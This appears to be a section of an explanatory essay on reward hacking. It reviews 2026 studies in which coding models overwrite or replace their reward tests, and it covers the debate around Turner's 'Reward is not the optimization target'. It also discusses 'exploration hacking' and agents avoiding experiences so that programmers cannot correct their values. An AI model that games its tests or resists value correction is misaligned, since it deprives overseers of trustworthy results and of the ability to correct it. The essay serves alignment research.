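Several studies from 2026 follow the early stages of a hack in ordinary training, without an exploration bonus. In *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), two small models trained on programming problems could overwrite the tests that determined their reward. From the first step, the models tried to do this in a large share of their responses, but most attempts failed because they wrote new tests that their own programs couldn't pass. The models then began solving the problems legitimately. Later they returned to hacking, this time successfully, by replacing the tests with print statements, and this behavior dominated the rest of training.

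The models found the second version of the hack even though the rewards had discouraged the first. The paper suggests that honest practice taught them what a passable output looks like. If so, a model's initial probability of producing a working exploit can be much lower than the chance that training will find it.

*SimHack* describes similar dynamics statistically. Its coding environments contained two loopholes, and it defines the onset of hacking as the first step at which at least half of the responses hack. Drawing more responses per prompt made the onset earlier, as did ordering the problems from easy to hard. We would expect the effect of more responses if the model finds hacks through sampling. If each response has a 1 percent chance of containing a particular hack, the chance of seeing it at least once is 15 percent in 16 responses and 47 percent in 64. Choosing a better order for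 the same problems kept training free of widespread hacking for almost twice as long.

A hack can also spread from one environment to another. *Countdown-Code* (2026) trained models in an environment built for studying reward hacking and then tested them on HumanEval, a separate set of programming problems. One coding model's hacking rate rose from 4 percent before any training to 41 percent afterwards. Another model's rate rose from 3 percent after learning from examples to 17 percent after reinforcement learning. A model that has found one exploit may therefore start its next task with a much higher probability of finding another. The calculations that assume a fixed starting probability don't account for this.

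Language models can discover some hacks without training. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), models played ten games of Wordle in a row, with a memory of earlier games and a way to find the hidden solution. They often needed several games to discover the hack, but once they had used it, they almost always used it again. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, indicates in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that capable agents may also look for weaknesses in a scorer by reasoning about it, without any bonus.

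## Do the theorems refute the view that trained agents need never meet the bug?

Language models find some hacks, but nothing guarantees that they will find any particular one. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner, an alignment researcher with a doctorate in reinforcement learning theory, argues more generally that capable agents in the real world won't explore enough to find every large reward. He also argues that theorems that imply otherwise don't apply to these agents. Several other alignment researchers replied, and much of the disagreement was about exploration.

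### Turner's argument

Turner argues against the expectation that training produces "reward optimizers". He defines these as agents that reliably choose getting the reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting the reward.

In Turner's main example, a person presses a button to reward an agent each time it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led to the act, such as recognising rubbish and grasping it. The agent may later work out that the button is the source of its reward, but its training never strengthened a tendency to pursue the button, so Turner sees no reason why it would. In his view, reward is a reinforcement schedule that shapes what the agent does and shouldn't be read as a description of the agent's goal.

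He then turns to the theorems, using value iteration as his example. This algorithm keeps a table of values and repeatedly passes each state's value back to the states that lead to it. In the ten rooms, the first pass gives room 10 a value of 1, each later pass carries that value back one room, and after ten passes the best plan in room 1 is to walk to the sensor. Turner imagines a hugely rewarding drug on the other side of the world, which the agent would set out to reach after enough passes. He argues that real agents won't explore this way, because one that tried every action even once would soon kill itself, and so the convergence theorems "don't apply even a little—even in spirit".

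Value iteration is an odd example because it doesn't explore. It starts with a full table of rewards and transitions, so the faulty sensor's effect is in its data from the beginning. The objection fits Q-learning better. Its classic theorem requires the agent to try every state-action pair infinitely often, with learning rates that shrink neither too fast nor too slowly. Exploration guarantees require only a limited number of tries.

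In a later comment, Turner extends the objection to these weaker requirements. A language model in training won't try every sequence of tokens once, let alone infinitely often, and he expects even finite-time guarantees to take effect too late to matter. He adds that an agent that can alter its own training could set its learning rate to zero. Q-learning changes its estimate by the learning rate times the error, so at a rate of zero the estimate would stay the same even after a thousand sensor readings.

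His point about time is hard to dispute, because R-max's general bound is enormous even for ten states. His point about death depends on where the agent is trained. A coding agent that wrecks its sandbox loses one episode, and the designers then start a fresh copy. Where mistakes are permanent, the Try Everything lemma supports him, since it leads to much the same conclusion about the most thorough explorers.

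### One implication, read in two directions

According to the theorems, an agent with a guarantee finds any bug the guarantee covers, if the gain is large enough and the run long enough. Turner says that real agents will leave some of these bugs alone, which implies that they lack the guarantee. That implication is the contrapositive of the theorems, so the theorems and Turner's claim can't refute each other. Anyone who cites the theorems against Turner has to show that a particular training method satisfies their premises, and nobody has done this for the deep methods in common use.

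An agent without an exploration guarantee can still find the bug. Turner is right that the learning algorithm won't make an agent explore "wireheading" (taking control of its own reward), but the agent may do so anyway. The evolution strategy that found the Q*bert bug had no such guarantee, and neither did the coding models that overwrote their tests.

The remaining disagreement is about which training methods come close to the premises. In 2023 Turner added a note limiting the essay to model-free policy gradient methods such as PPO, which make a network more likely to repeat actions that scored well and don't plan with a model of the environment. Oliver Sourbut doubts that methods this simple will be the first to produce general intelligence. He expects agents that combine a world model with creative exploration to make exploratory leaps much more readily, perhaps including leaps to something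 like wireheading.

Turner accepts that some systems optimise reward. His examples are AIXI, an idealised agent that plans over all computable environments, and any system that gets most of its power from explicitly searching for reward. He doesn't include AlphaZero, whose search relies on a learned estimate of value. Gwern Branwen, a writer on machine learning, disagrees with Turner and argues that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms.

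Charlie Steiner proposed a test in the discussion of *Reward is not the optimization target*. An agent does a simple task near its starting point in a grid. Later in the episode, an automatic system elsewhere in the grid sets a pattern of buttons, which determines the reward through a rule that is slightly hard to learn. The pattern reflects the agent's success 99 percent of the time and is random otherwise. An agent that reached the buttons could set them itself.

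Steiner expects an ordinary gradient-trained agent to learn the task and never touch the buttons, provided that pressing them at random usually brings a very bad reward. He expects a sizeable fraction of model-based agents to learn to manipulate the buttons even then, and Agent57, an Atari agent designed for hard exploration problems, to do so more successfully. Turner replied that he would make roughly similar predictions, and that his claim concerns buttons the agent can't easily reach early in training. Steiner answered that the changes that let an agent beat Montezuma's Revenge are very similar to those that make it act as if reward motivated it. Turner hadn't looked at Agent57 in detail but expected otherwise. The treasure room curse, which Go-Explore found in Montezuma's Revenge, somewhat supports Steiner's point, but it is evidence from one game, and his test is still only a set of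 predictions.

### Visiting, reinforcement and pursuit

People in this debate often merge three claims: that the agent triggers the bug at least once, that training then makes it use the bug more often, and that it comes to pursue reward itself, including in new situations.

For a tabular learner with a guarantee, the theorems establish the first two claims for every bug they cover, and they establish part of the third. Turner's definition of a reward optimizer refers only to choices, and within its training environment an agent with low regret must nearly always choose the sensor over work that yields less reward. But the theorems don't extend to a changed environment. If the designers repair the sensor after R-max has marked every pair as known, the agent will keep walking to room 10 in every episode for a reward of 0, because it has always followed its table and it never revises a known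 pair.

For neural networks, even the second claim can fail after the first has come true. Policy gradient methods change the network in the direction

∇J = E[ R · Σ ∇ log π(a|s) ]

where J is the expected return, R is the return of an episode, and the sum runs over the actions taken in it. Each episode makes its own actions more likely in proportion to its return, so a rare episode has little influence on the average. Take an agent in the ten rooms with a single adjustable number, the probability p of going "right" in any room. Its expected return is

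J = p¹⁰ + 0.05(1 − p)(1 + 9(1 − p))

The first term comes from the sensor and the second from work. Training raises p when the slope of J is positive, which happens only above about 0.685.

| Starting p | How often the agent sets off the sensor | Where the exact gradient leads |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Once in 1,024 episodes | Work |
| 0.6 | Once in 165 | Work |
| 0.68 | Once in 47 | Work |
| 0.7 | Once in 35 | Sensor |
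| 0.9 | Once in 3 | Sensor |

An agent that starts at 0.6 and learns slowly will set off the sensor several times in its first thousand episodes and still end up working. The threshold is specific to this example, since a real network has many more parameters and can treat each room differently. But the example shows that an agent can meet a bug repeatedly, receive the full reward each time, and still learn to do something else.

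The third claim caused the most argument. Wei Dai imagined an agent that receives its reward as an input, becomes curious about the number, and asks itself whether trying to increase it would be good or bad. If the agent answers "bad", a small change that makes it answer "good" would bring more reward, so training should favour that change. Quintin Pope objected that the training algorithm wouldn't find that change, because it gets no gradient towards an answer the agent never tries. Matthew Gray replied that if some parameter already controls how strongly the network seeks reward, the gradient should push that parameter upwards.

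Both can be right. The expected gradient includes every response with a positive probability, as Gray's argument requires, but training estimates it from samples, and a response that never appears in the samples contributes nothing to the estimate. Sourbut's exception is that a network can generalise, so reinforcing one action may make a similar untried action more likely. None of the tabular theorems establishes how far this will go.

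Turner had also asked why an early agent would think about reward. He argued that an agent putting rubbish away in a blue room might as well think about keeping the wall blue as about reward. In 2025 he added that he hadn't understood in 2022 that pretraining would make thoughts about reward available to a language model early in reinforcement learning. He also said that training on human feedback may well reinforce those thoughts. He still considers the question empirical.

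### Bugs that are everywhere

Paul Christiano's reply to *Reward is not the optimization target* doesn't rely on an exploration theorem. He expects that, in a system with a sophisticated understanding of the world, choosing actions because they should lead to reward will tend to outperform trying to complete the task. He also expects that gradient descent will tend to select the policy that scores better. He doesn't think incomplete exploration changes this unless the reward matches the task perfectly in practice, which he calls an extremely strong condition.

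Turner answers that selecting for reward also selects for whatever accompanies it. If the agent gets reward only at the goal, and the goal is the only red object, then training selects just as strongly for reaching red objects. This holds as long as the two always coincide during training. Lukas Finnveden thinks it plausible where the only large discrepancy between them would come from seizing control of the reward, and less plausible where small discrepancies are always present. Steve Byrnes agrees that the higher-scoring policy has an advantage, other things being equal, but notes that regularisation, for example, could favour a policy that scores slightly worse.

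The view that agents need never meet the bug is much stronger for some bugs than for others. The faulty sensor in room 10 is isolated and ten steps away. But if a human rater slightly overrates confident answers, the bug appears in the first batch of training data, and any agent that sometimes sounds confident will meet it.

### Agents that avoid the experience

An agent might also miss a bug by avoiding it. In Turner's example, training has reinforced an agent for collecting raspberries, each worth a reward of 1. It then faces a maze with a blueberry worth 100. If it can predict that eating the blueberry would retrain it to seek blueberries, and so to collect fewer raspberries, it may never enter the maze, and the experience would never enter its training data. Byrnes compares this to how he avoids addictive drugs.

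Jacob Cannell finds the combination bizarre, because an agent that can predict how a reward would change it can also predict the reward. He bets that EfficientZero, a model-based algorithm, would choose the blueberry. His argument is strong for an agent that plans directly for predicted reward, but weaker for one that chooses by learned values, which may still favour raspberries. Daniel Filan's doubt is that training in a complicated environment should itself reinforce a habit of trying new things in case they are good. Turner expects bad experiences to refine that habit, so that the agent tries new things except those likely to change its values for the worse.

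This kind of avoidance is possible only if the part of the system that training shapes also chooses what to try. In R-max, a fixed rule determines each action from the table, and learned preferences can't override it. Random actions imposed from outside also bypass the agent's preferences, but they help find only nearby bugs. Researchers now study this possibility in language models as "exploration hacking", in which a model influences its own training by choosing what to explore.

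Byrnes says he isn't proposing this as a safety measure. He would be glad if agents could permanently avoid wireheading, but very unhappy if they locked in their values before those values were exactly what the programmers wanted. An agent that avoids the blueberry to protect its taste for raspberries would, for the same reason, avoid letting the programmers correct its values.

### What the designers give up

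Turner advises keeping the reward button away from the agent until the agent can model what pressing it would do. Designers can follow this advice when they know where the button is. For bugs they don't know about, they would have to rely on the agent not reaching them, and then they can't also have a guarantee that it will find good solutions nobody foresaw.

Which is better depends on what the designers expect to find. Suppose they think that room 10 contains a real prize with probability w, a faulty sensor with probability f, and otherwise nothing. Once exploration is over, an agent with a guarantee earns an intended reward per episode of 1 if there is a prize, 0 if there is a faulty sensor, and 0.5 if there is nothing. An agent that never leaves room 1 always earns 0.5. The guarantee therefore raises the intended reward by 0.5(w − f) per episode on average, so it helps if a prize is more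 likely than a fault.

If exploiting the fault also does damage, with an intended reward of −10 per episode, the guarantee is worth 0.5w − 10.5f, which is positive only if a prize is more than 21 times as likely as a fault. Designers who want an agent to discover new proofs in a sandbox may reasonably accept those odds. Designers of an agent that controls a power station would need to be far more confident in the reward.
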